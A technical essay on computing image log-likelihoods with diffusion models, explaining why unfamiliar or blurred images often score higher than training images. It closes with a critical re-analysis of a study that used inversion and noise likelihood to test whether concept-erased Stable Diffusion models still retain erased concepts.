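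The likelihood therefore does not depend on anything the encoder discards. Two photographs that differ only in fine detail may have nearly the same compressed array, and so nearly the same likelihood, even if the decoder can reproduce only one of them. One can bound the pixel density by treating the encoder and decoder as probability distributions, as Pauline and colleagues do for variational autoencoders. This bound adds a term for reconstruction accuracy and another for the encoder's uncertainty, so the resulting number combines the quality of the autoencoder with what the diffusion model has learned.

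The compressed values are already continuous, so they don't need dequantising, but their scale affects the likelihood. Stable Diffusion 1.4 multiplies the encoder's output by 0.18215 before diffusion. Measuring density before this step instead of after it would change every NLL by $16{,}384 \times |\ln 0.18215|$, or about 27,900 nats. The encoder also returns a mean and a variance for each value, so the software can use the mean or draw a random sample, which give different scores. For these reasons, bits per dimension from a latent model are not comparable with those from a pixel model.

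The log-likelihood also depends on the prompt. The ODE yields $\log p(z_0\mid c)$, and each prompt $c$ defines a different flow. The same picture of a church therefore has one log-likelihood under the prompt "a church", another under "a dog" and a third under an empty prompt. Researchers who invert a photograph must choose a prompt before they compute its likelihood.

Classifier-free guidance creates a more serious difficulty. With guidance scale $w$, the sampler replaces the conditional score with

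$$s_w(z,t) = s_\theta(z,t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[s_\theta(z,t,c) - s_\theta(z,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt. Setting $w = 1$ gives the ordinary conditional model, and text-to-image samplers commonly use values well above 1. The guided velocity still defines a flow, so the change-of-variables formula still returns a number. But that number is the density of the guided flow, not of the conditional model that training produced.

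The one-dimensional example shows how much the conditional and guided log-densities can differ. Let the data without a prompt have variance 1, as before, and let the data that match the prompt have variance 0.25. With noise of variance 99, the conditional flow stretches every number by a factor of about 20, and guidance with $w = 2$ raises this to about 40. The guided sampler therefore produces numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the data that match the prompt. Guidance lowers the log-density at $x = 1$ from −2.23 to −7.42 and raises it at $x = 0$ from −0.23 to +0.46.

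The guided flow does not sample from the sharpened conditional distribution, which is proportional to $p(x\mid c)^2/p(x)$ when $w = 2$. The guided score at each noise level is the score of such a product, but the products at successive noise levels are not noisy versions of one another. In the example, the sharpened distribution has a standard deviation of 0.38, which differs from both the conditional and guided values.

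Computing the likelihood with $w = 1$ avoids the mismatch. Karczewski and colleagues also derived a formula that tracks the density of one flow along the path of another. They used it for a different sampler, but it could also track the conditional density along a guided path, with the network's estimate in place of the true score. Both results describe the conditional model, but most pictures people generate with Stable Diffusion come from the guided one.

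## Why can unfamiliar images receive a higher likelihood than the training images?

Likelihood can support an inversion claim only if images like the training data score higher than images unlike it. The first broad evidence that familiar images often score lower came from normalizing flows, an older type of generator that turns an image into Gaussian noise through a fixed series of invertible layers. As with the probability-flow ODE, a flow's log-density is the sum of a prior term and a volume term. But computing it requires neither an ODE solver nor random probes, so errors from those sources cannot explain the lower scores.

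Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They expected test images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, to have a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images. They ran the same test with FashionMNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, and MNIST, handwritten digits. The table gives the average NLL in bits per dimension; a lower NLL means a higher likelihood.

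| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images | Same unfamiliar images, under a Glow trained on their own collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 (CIFAR-10) | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 (FashionMNIST) | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. For the 784-pixel greyscale images, the gap is about 880 bits.

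The whole distribution of SVHN scores lay above that of CIFAR-10, so a few extreme images did not cause the result. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that SVHN scored higher than the training images under Glow models trained on CelebA faces and on ImageNet. Two other kinds of generator, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. SVHN scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

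The failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, so someone who tested a likelihood check only on this model would conclude that it works.

### Neither term is reliable alone

Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihood into its prior and volume terms to find out why SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10. The prior term was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher by enough to give SVHN the higher total.

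Dropping the volume term and scoring only the recovered noise is not a reliable fix. To test whether the volume term was responsible, they trained a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Only the prior term can differ between images in this version, so it accounts for SVHN's entire advantage.

A check based on the recovered noise would therefore have favoured the familiar images under one Glow model and the unfamiliar images under the other, although both were trained on the same photographs. The result depends on how each architecture divides the log-density between the two terms.

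There is little reason to trust the prior term more in diffusion models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) applied DDIM inversion to images from collections their models had not been trained on and got approximately Gaussian noise, although it sometimes contained visible traces of the original image. Noise of roughly the usual length has roughly the usual prior density, whatever the image shows. The remaining differences in density may reflect smoothness, since Staniszewski and colleagues found that plain areas of an image produce recovered noise with too little variation.

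### Diffusion models rank house numbers above photographs

The full ODE log-likelihood fails on the same pair of collections. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) computed it for diffusion models trained on several collections. Heng and colleagues ran similar tests with the negative ELBO.

Both report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means that unfamiliar images almost always have the higher likelihood.

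| Training images | Unfamiliar images | ODE likelihood (Kamkari and colleagues) | ELBO (Heng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.360 | 0.574 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | | 0.521 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | SVHN | | 0.105 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | | 0.814 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.240 | |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.952 | |
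| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.996 | |

An AUROC of 0.064 means that the house number has the higher likelihood in about 94 per cent of random pairs of a house number and a photograph. Using the ELBO instead of the ODE likelihood does not solve the problem, since it gives an AUROC of 0.091. As with Glow, the ranking is nearly perfect when the model has instead learned house numbers and the unfamiliar images are photographs.

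The CelebA model is the closest match to the face models that Ramachandran and colleagues used to reconstruct doodles. It was trained only on faces, yet it assigns a higher likelihood to a house number than to a face in about 90 per cent of pairs. If likelihood were the supplementary test for an inversion claim, house numbers would pass it more easily than faces.

The CIFAR-100 result may matter more for claims about concepts. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of object. An AUROC of 0.521 is close to guessing, so the ELBO gives almost no information about whether an object belongs to a class the model has learned. Researchers who ask whether a model represents churches usually make this kind of comparison, between photographs with similar textures but different contents.

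The two CelebA results for the CIFAR-10 model disagree, at 0.360 and 0.574. Image preparation and the difference between the models may explain some of this gap. Heng and colleagues found that image preparation had a large effect on their own detector, which uses the path from image to noise. It scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA when only the CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged from a smaller size, which blurs them. The score fell to 0.502 when both collections were enlarged in the same way, because the detector had been separating blurred images from sharp ones.

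*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN a lower NLL than CIFAR-10. *Conditional Generative Modeling for Images, 3D Animations, and Video* (2023) reports the same for continuous normalizing flows, which compute density with the same formula as the probability-flow ODE.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a contrary result, an AUROC of 0.941 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for a score written $\mathcal L_\theta^{<T}$. The notation suggests that the score sums loss terms over noise levels below the last one. If it weights those levels differently from the ELBO, that could reverse the ranking. A score called "likelihood-based" may therefore be quite different from the image log-likelihood.

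### Blurred photographs and cartoons have the highest densities

The unfamiliar images in these comparisons all come from another dataset. Karczewski and colleagues instead searched for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest densities.

Their method starts with the ordinary sampler and stops at an intermediate noise level. From there it follows the random sampler's equation with the fresh noise left out:

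$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f(y,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_y\log p_t(y)$$

This equation has the same form as the probability-flow ODE but uses the full score term instead of half of it, so it pulls the image more strongly towards dense regions. If the data were Gaussian, it would end at approximately the most probable clean image for the given noisy one. For photographs it is only an approximation, but it works well. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none had a higher likelihood.

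The resulting images depend on the noise level at which the method takes over. A high level gives nearly blank images, a moderate level gives cartoon-like drawings, and a low level gives blurry pictures. The training datasets contained no cartoons.

For a model trained on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the average NLL fell from 1.01 bits per dimension for ordinary samples to −4.01 for the densest set, a difference of about 987,000 bits per image over 196,608 coordinates. For a model trained on churches, it fell from 0.77 to −1.15. These negative values are valid for a density, but they are not file sizes, because a code for whole-number pixel values cannot have a negative length. They come from density peaks narrower than a single brightness level.

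Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real face photographs. Blurring raised the likelihood every time, and stronger blur raised it further. They then compared each image's likelihood with its size as a compressed PNG file, a rough measure of how much information the image contains. Images with smaller files had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97 per cent.

That figure pools 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, from no blur to a blur 50 pixels wide, which removes most of the detail from a 256-pixel picture. Much of the correlation must come from the blurring. The result shows that removing detail raises the likelihood, but the correlation among sharp photographs could be much weaker.

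The effect also occurs in models that work in a compressed space. When Karczewski and colleagues used the high-density sampler with Stable Diffusion 2.1, it again produced cartoon-like or blurry pictures, even though each prompt began with "A photo of".

A likelihood check would therefore favor an inversion that loses detail. If one method reconstructs a church sharply and another produces a blurred version, the blurred version is likely to have the higher density. The doodles from the earlier face-model experiment may also have a higher density because most of a doodle is blank.

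### Simple images need fewer bits

One explanation begins with an identity. Let $q$ be the distribution of some set of images and $p$ the model. The average NLL of those images under the model is

$$\mathbb E_q[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the average NLL that the images would have under their true distribution. It is low for simple, predictable images. The KL divergence is the increase in average NLL from using the model instead of that distribution. Unfamiliar images therefore receive a higher likelihood on average than familiar ones whenever their entropy is lower by more than their KL divergence is higher.

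According to Kamkari and colleagues, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem proposed in 2021 that this difference in entropy causes the failure. The Glow results allow a rough test. SVHN images, which show house numbers, need 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10, so the mismatched model adds about 1,020 bits per image. CIFAR-10 photographs under their own model need 1.407 more bits per dimension than SVHN images do under theirs, or about 4,320 more bits per image. Subtracting the 1,020 bits from this gap leaves SVHN's advantage of 3,300 bits under the CIFAR-10 model.

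The identity also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. When the model is trained on house numbers, photographs have higher entropy and also a mismatch term, and both lower their likelihood. These calculations use learned models in place of the true distributions, so 2.057 probably overestimates SVHN's entropy. If the true entropy is lower, SVHN's advantage from lower entropy and its mismatch term are both larger by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

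However, entropy alone cannot determine the ranking. Kamkari and colleagues scored Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, under two models trained on FashionMNIST. The AUROC was 0.085 for a normalizing flow and 0.952 for a diffusion model. The clothing and character images were the same for both models, so the entropies were identical. The ranking reversed because the mismatch between model and data differed.

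Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier offered a more specific account based on variance. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic curve around the average image $x_0$, which CIFAR-10 and SVHN roughly share. With $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ for the covariances of the unfamiliar and training images, the difference in average log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p] - \mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{\text{train}})\bigr\}$$

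The matrix $\nabla^2\log p(x_0)$ describes how sharply the log-density curves. In Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of the constant-volume Glow, the log-density curves downwards in every colour channel whatever the network's weights, so images that vary less around the average have a higher likelihood. SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10 in all three channels. Its variances, summed over all pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting "inside of" CIFAR-10.

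They tested this explanation by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance but leaves the content recognisable. The likelihood rose for both datasets. The explanation also correctly predicts that SVHN and CIFAR-10 score higher than ImageNet under a model trained on ImageNet, since ImageNet has the largest variance of the three.

But pixel variance seems too weak to explain the size of the gap. A simple model that treats every pixel as an independent Gaussian with the CIFAR-10 variances would give house numbers an average advantage of about 385 bits per image, or 12 per cent of the gap that Glow showed.

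The correlation between neighbouring pixels can affect the likelihood more than their variance does. Suppose a Gaussian model gives two neighbouring pixels a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.95. If both pixels vary 20 per cent less in the images being scored, the average log-likelihood rises by 0.20 nats. If the variances stay the same but the correlation is 0.99, making the pair smoother than the training data, it rises by 0.39 nats. Over 1,536 such pairs, the extra smoothness adds about 600 nats. Blurring an image raises the correlation between its neighbouring pixels in the same way.

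### Fine detail that many images share

Low entropy explains why simple images need few bits, but not why a model trained on different images needs so few extra bits to encode them. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no house numbers, needed only about 16 per cent more bits for house-number images than a Glow trained on house numbers.

Kamkari and colleagues credit one explanation to two 2020 studies of flows, by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues. A flow's convolutional layers respond mainly to fine local features and correlations between nearby pixels. Photographs of dogs and of house numbers both contain edges, smooth patches and gradual changes of colour. A model that predicts these well will give both kinds of image a high density, because most of the bits in an image describe local detail and very few describe what the image shows. A label that picks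 one of ten equally common classes carries 3.3 bits, while Glow uses roughly 10,600 bits to encode an average CIFAR-10 photograph.

Kamkari and colleagues suggest that other generators behave similarly, though the evidence they cite comes from flows. The ELBO makes this plausible for diffusion models because it depends on how accurately the network predicts added noise. The network can do this well in a clear sky, where almost any speckle must be noise, but less well in grass or gravel, where speckles may be part of the picture.

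A Gaussian example gives a sense of the size. Suppose the surrounding pixels predict a pixel's true value with an error variance of $v$, and the noisy image contains noise of variance 0.01. The smallest possible squared error in the predicted noise is

$$\frac{0.99\,v}{0.99\,v+0.01}$$

on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. In a textured area with $v=0.1$ the error is 0.91. In a smooth area with $v=0.001$ it is 0.09. The network does not need to know whether the smooth area belongs to a face, a church or a house number. It only needs to have learned what smooth areas look like, and any collection of photographs teaches that.

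If this account is right, likelihood should work better when the model is given only high-level features of the image, without the fine detail. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with flows, and researchers have since tried it with diffusion models.

### High density with almost no probability

The models do not generate these high-density images in ordinary use. A CIFAR-10 model does not produce house numbers, and a face model does not produce cartoons. This is possible because the probability of sampling from a region depends on its volume as well as its density. For example, the zero vector has the highest density under the noise prior, but samples almost never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume.

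Kamkari and colleagues build their explanation on this idea, which Zhang and colleagues had also proposed in 2021. They illustrate it with a model of points in three dimensions that has two Gaussian clusters. The "familiar" cluster is a thin sheet, with width $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The "unfamiliar" cluster is a thin thread, with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The thread receives only a tiny share $\delta$ of the total probability. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

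$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} \approx \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the density on the thread is 100 times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from it.

The effect is far stronger for images because they have many more dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues measure an image's complexity by its local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways it can vary while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. A picture of a crowded street has more of these dimensions than a picture of a blank wall. If the unfamiliar images have $k$ fewer such dimensions than the training images, the ratio becomes $\delta(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$. With $\sigma/\varepsilon=10$ and $k=100$, the model could assign the unfamiliar images only $10^{-50}$ of the probability and still give them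 a density $10^{50}$ times higher than that of the training images.

Training barely penalizes such peaks. If a model gives a share $\delta$ of its probability to images outside the training distribution, the average NLL of the training images rises by about $\delta$ nats. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, the rise is far too small to notice, so a model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still have extremely high densities elsewhere.

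The argument explains why the failure depends on complexity. If unfamiliar images were more complex than the training images, a high density would come with a large volume, and the model would generate them often. The argument does not explain why the density peaks fall on house numbers, which Kamkari and colleagues attribute to shared local features.

They tested the explanation by adding an estimate of the intrinsic dimension to the likelihood. Their detector accepts an image as familiar only if both values are high. For the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.064 to 0.944, and for FashionMNIST against MNIST it rose from 0.240 to 0.912. On CelebA it rose from 0.360 to only 0.648, so low dimension does not fully explain the failure.

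These scores are also somewhat optimistic. The detector has two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds reject the same share of familiar images. The reported AUROC uses the best pair for each share, but identifying that pair requires examples of the unfamiliar images. Kamkari and colleagues also report that, on image collections, their estimator gives very different dimensions from established methods. They suggest that the detector works because it needs only the ranking of images by estimated dimension.

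Another common explanation is also based on the difference between density and probability. According to this explanation, samples fall in the typical set, so a check should reject images whose likelihood is too high.

### The ranking depends on the coordinates

The density of an image depends partly on how the software represents the image as numbers, which the explanations so far do not take into account. According to Kamkari and colleagues' summary, Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that this dependence is why unfamiliar images can receive a higher likelihood than the training images.

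If $y$ is an invertible function of $x$, the change-of-variables formula gives $p_Y(y)=p_X(x)/|dy/dx|$. Take a pixel whose brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1:

$$\text{stored as } x:\qquad p(0.1)=1,\quad p(0.9)=1$$

$$\text{stored as } y=x^2:\qquad p_Y=\frac{1}{2x},\ \text{ which is } 5 \text{ for } x=0.1 \text{ and } 0.56 \text{ for } x=0.9$$

The dark and bright pixels have equal density in the original units, but squaring the values gives the dark pixel nine times the density of the bright one. Storing the square root instead gives the bright pixel three times the density of the dark one. The pixels, their probabilities and the information stored are the same in all three cases.

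Squaring each of 3,072 independent values would give a uniformly dark image a log-likelihood about 6,750 nats higher than a uniformly bright one, nearly three times SVHN's advantage under Glow. The example is realistic because ordinary image files already store brightness as a nonlinear function of the amount of light.

Rescaling every image by the same factor shifts all log-densities equally, so their ranking stays the same. A transformation can change the ranking only if it stretches the space around some images more than others. An autoencoder does this, so a likelihood ranking in Stable Diffusion's compressed space may not match one in pixel space. The ratio of two densities at the same image avoids this problem because the stretching factor cancels.

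Kamkari and colleagues question whether coordinates are the cause. They think it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If so, the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is zero at every SVHN house number in any coordinate system, and a perfect model would assign those images zero density. But a diffusion model's ODE starts from Gaussian noise, which has positive density everywhere, so the learned density is also positive at every image. Changing the coordinates can therefore change how images rank by learned density.

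Coordinate dependence also does not predict which images will score highest. Researchers have mostly used ordinary pixel values, and in those units smooth, simple images repeatedly receive higher likelihoods. Entropy and local detail explain this pattern better. The coordinate argument does show that even an excellent model's correctly computed likelihoods are not guaranteed to rank images by familiarity.

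### Likelihood works better on features, but tests a different model

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* defends likelihood, arguing that it fails because it is computed in image space. In the paper's method, an encoder network first turns each image into a shorter list of features. A diffusion model fitted to the training images' features is then used to compute the density of a new image's features.

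In one example, the features come from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, at the layer just before the final classification, where much of the pixel detail is gone. The density separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN better on these features than in image space. Based on experiments on larger benchmarks, the paper concludes that likelihood is effective on features from encoders trained with or without class labels.

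These results support the idea that local detail causes much of the failure, since the same kind of likelihood works once the encoder has removed the detail. An encoder that keeps the detail should help less. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels, which may be why blurry pictures and cartoons still have high densities in its compressed space.

There is also a theoretical case for likelihood. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that likelihood is the optimal detector if the unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any chosen rate of false alarms, the lemma says that the best test for deciding between two known distributions compares the ratio

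$$\frac{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}$$

with a threshold. If the denominator is the same everywhere, ranking images by the ratio is the same as ranking them by $p_{\text{familiar}}$.

The condition is hard to meet in pixel space, where a uniform distribution produces images that look like television static. House numbers, doodles and blurred faces are much more concentrated, so the theorem does not cover them. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates, so a distribution that is uniform over features is generally not uniform over pixels. The theorem therefore supports using likelihood in a feature space where unfamiliar images are spread evenly, provided the model's density is accurate.

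Even a perfect feature-based detector would not provide the missing check on inversion, because an inversion claim is about what a particular generator, such as Stable Diffusion, has learned. The feature method fits a second model to the output of a separate encoder. That model produces feature vectors and has no decoder to turn them into images.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a generator represents churches, and fits such a detector to the features of the generator's training images. A high score would show that the new photograph resembles those images. But the calculation never uses the generator, so replacing it with a randomly initialised network would leave the score unchanged. Even a perfectly accurate detector would therefore fail that negative control.

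## What did the check show when it was applied to models with erased concepts?

Developers sometimes want a trained text-to-image model to stop producing certain content, such as nudity or imitations of a particular painter. Retraining without the unwanted images is usually too expensive, so they alter the trained model until prompts for that content produce something else. Researchers call this concept erasure. Testing with ordinary prompts can show that the altered model no longer responds to a word, but not whether another input could still make it produce the images.

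In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (CVPR 2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues combined inversion with a likelihood score to examine models with erased concepts. Unlike the feature-based detectors, their method runs the generator being tested, so the result can in principle depend on what that generator has learned.

### The hypothesis and the measure

They hypothesise that a model that has forgotten a concept should have no likely noise vector that reproduces a good image of it. They use "memory" for a model's ability to generate an image or concept with reasonable likelihood, whether it comes from training images or from generalisation. By this definition, a face model that reconstructs doodles from likely noise remembers doodles, so whether a model has forgotten a concept depends on which noise counts as likely.

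The researchers tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored the unmodified model for comparison. The six concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish). Not every method covered every concept, so there were 42 erased models. For each concept, they collected captioned images that show it and took reference images without it from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs.

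They inverted the images with ReNoise, which refines the noise estimate several times within each inversion step. They used 50 steps with five refinements each, and prompted the model with each image's caption. The caption makes the test fairer because many erasure methods mainly change how the model responds to text.

Each image then received two scores, the PSNR of its reconstruction and the NLL of its recovered noise under the noise prior. The NLL includes only the prior term of the image log-likelihood, so it depends only on the length of the recovered noise vector. It would stay the same if erasure changed only the vector's direction or how the flow stretches space around the image.

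Rusanovsky and colleagues found the raw NLLs hard to interpret, so they compared whole sets of them with the earth mover's distance (EMD). This is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. With $E$ for the images of the erased concept, $R$ for the reference images and $\mathcal N$ for random draws from the noise prior, their relative distance is

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\bigl(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\bigr)}{\mathrm{EMD}\bigl(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\bigr)}$$

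A ratio near 1 means both sets of recovered noise are about equally far from ordinary noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues hoped to see a high ratio after successful erasure, which should make the noise recovered from images of the concept unlikely without changing the noise recovered from other images. Their example of success, a ratio of about 43, comes from a normal distribution chosen for illustration, not from measurements of a model.

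### Erased and unmodified models score alike

The table gives the range over the erased models for each concept, beside the unmodified model.

| Concept | Erased models | PSNR, erased (dB) | PSNR, unmodified (dB) | Ratio, erased | Ratio, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 34.05–34.32 | 34.21 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Church | 7 | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 7 | 32.29–32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
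| Garbage truck | 7 | 28.93–29.01 | 28.97 | 1.05–1.94 | 1.98 |
| Tench | 7 | 31.40–31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 6 | 27.17–27.60 | 27.61 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erasure did not remove the concepts from the models. Every model reconstructed the erased concept with an average PSNR above 25 dB, and no ratio was close to 43. Many erased models also have ratios similar to the unmodified model's.

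If erasure moved a concept to less likely noise, the ratio should be higher for the erased model than for the unmodified one. It was higher in only 9 of the 42 erased models, lower in 30, and the same to two decimal places in 3. Taken literally, these results would mean that most of the erased models retain the concept better than the unmodified model does.

The PSNRs are even less informative about erasure. All eight models in the tench comparison scored 31.40 or 31.41 dB. The erased models and the original share an autoencoder, and the detail it loses in compression probably limits them all to about this PSNR. A model would have to invert very badly to score noticeably lower.

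The tench ratios are also hard to reconcile with the intended interpretation. Rusanovsky and colleagues write that a ratio below 1 indicates something wrong with the model, and later that it seems to indicate that only the text link was erased. But unmodified Stable Diffusion also has a ratio below 1 for tench, at 0.52.

A ratio can also fall because the distance for the reference images has increased. EraseDiff, one of the nine methods, raised the distance for nudity images to about 5.5 times that of the unmodified model, and the distance for the reference photographs to almost 14 times. The resulting ratio of 0.54 is the lowest for nudity, so the measure ranks this model as the one that best retains the concept, even though EraseDiff had disrupted the inversion of every kind of image, ordinary photographs most of all.

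The network that always predicts zero noise is an extreme case of this problem. Its recovered noise is always very short, so both distances would be very large and nearly equal, and their ratio would be about 1. A network that had learned nothing would therefore appear to remember churches just as well as everything else.

### Did erasure fail, or does the ratio not respond to it?

The scores may be similar because erasure removed very little. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, in which the altered model tends not to generate a concept it still could, from removal, in which it loses the ability. If most of the nine methods only cause avoidance, inverting a church picture should give much the same result before and after erasure.

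Independent evidence supports this for some methods. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three art styles. When they used ordinary prompts for the erased concept, a classifier recognised it in at most 4.4 per cent of the images. When they searched for text inputs that might bring the concept back, the rate rose to 71.2 per cent for UCE, and to 31.8 and 65.9 per cent for two versions of ESD. Rusanovsky and colleagues also used UCE and ESD.

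The other explanation is that the ratio reflects smoothness, texture and other image statistics, and hardly responds to erasure. In the unmodified model, it ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes, a fourfold difference that erasure cannot have caused. Parachute pictures contain large areas of plain sky, which would reduce the norm of the recovered noise if Staniszewski and colleagues' findings hold here.

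Lu, Kriplani and colleagues' results also give this explanation some support, because other tests distinguish between erasure methods. In the search for text inputs, the concept was recovered in 0.6 per cent of images after erasure by gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, compared with 71.2 per cent for UCE. Two other methods, task vectors and STEREO, stayed below 7 per cent. These methods also did more damage to unrelated concepts. The relative distance did not differ this much between methods, but Rusanovsky and colleagues did not score any of the three methods that were most resistant to recovery, so we don't know whether their ratio would have risen for a more thorough erasure.

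Both explanations may be true. Erasure may have removed little, and the ratio might have stayed the same even if erasure had removed a great deal. To tell them apart, researchers would need a negative control, such as a version of Stable Diffusion trained from scratch without any pictures of churches. If that model gave a ratio of about 2 for churches, the measure would not be responding to knowledge of churches. If it gave a ratio of 43, the erased models' low ratios would be good evidence that they had kept the concept.

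The experiment had no model that had never learned the erased concept, because all 42 erased models started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had already learned all six concepts. The unmodified model is a positive control that shows what the measure gives when the concept is present. Training a second large model with one concept left out would have been very expensive, and Rusanovsky and colleagues note that retraining large models is often infeasible. But a control without the concept matters more here than in most experiments, because they test their hypothesis by failing to find a difference.

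### Two problems with the published numbers

The text of *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* gives 2.49 as the highest ratio, for parachutes after erasure with ESD. The table in the supplement gives 2.43 for the same case, which matches the two distances listed beside it, 386.0K and 159.1K. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, but anyone who quotes the maximum should check it against the code.

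The unit of the distances is a larger problem. For churches under the unmodified model, the table gives an earth mover's distance of 413.7K between the concept images and the noise prior. The NLLs are only around 23K, so an average shift between them cannot be 413.7K nats.

The Van Gogh distances are not ordinary distances. Under the unmodified model, the table lists 333.8K from the paintings to the noise prior, 189.5K from the noise prior to the reference images, and 751.1K from the paintings to the reference images. The last figure is larger than the sum of the first two, which is impossible for true distances but possible for squared ones.

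The figures fit a standard formula for the squared distance between two normal distributions with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$:

$$(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$$

For EraseDiff with nudity erased, the paper also plots the NLLs. The concept images have a mean of about 24.4K and a standard deviation of 486, and the reference images have a mean of about 24.9K and a standard deviation of 335. With these values, the formula reproduces all three tabulated distances to within the rounding of the means. The distances are therefore almost certainly in squared nats, although neither the paper nor its supplement states the unit.

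The numbers are easier to interpret as square roots. Under the unmodified model, church images are about 643 nats from the noise prior and reference images about 448, or roughly 7 and 5 standard deviations of the NLL of a random draw. So even this model recovers noise well outside the typical range from ordinary photographs. With square roots, the ratio of 2.06 becomes 1.43, and the 43 in the illustration of successful erasure becomes about 6.6.

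The square roots also reveal a limitation of the measure, which ignores whether the NLLs are above or below the typical value. For churches, the concept and reference images are 198 nats apart, close to the difference between their distances from the noise prior (643 and 448), so both sets must lie on the same side of the typical value. For Van Gogh, the paintings are 578 nats from the noise prior and the reference images 435, but the two sets are 867 nats apart. That is too far for both to lie on the same side, so the recovered noise must have NLLs above the typical value for one set and below it for the other.

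Van Gogh's paintings differ from the reference photographs by more than four times as much as the churches do, yet their ratio is lower (1.76 compared with 2.06). Using the ratio to rank the two concepts by their likelihood under the model would therefore put them in the wrong order.

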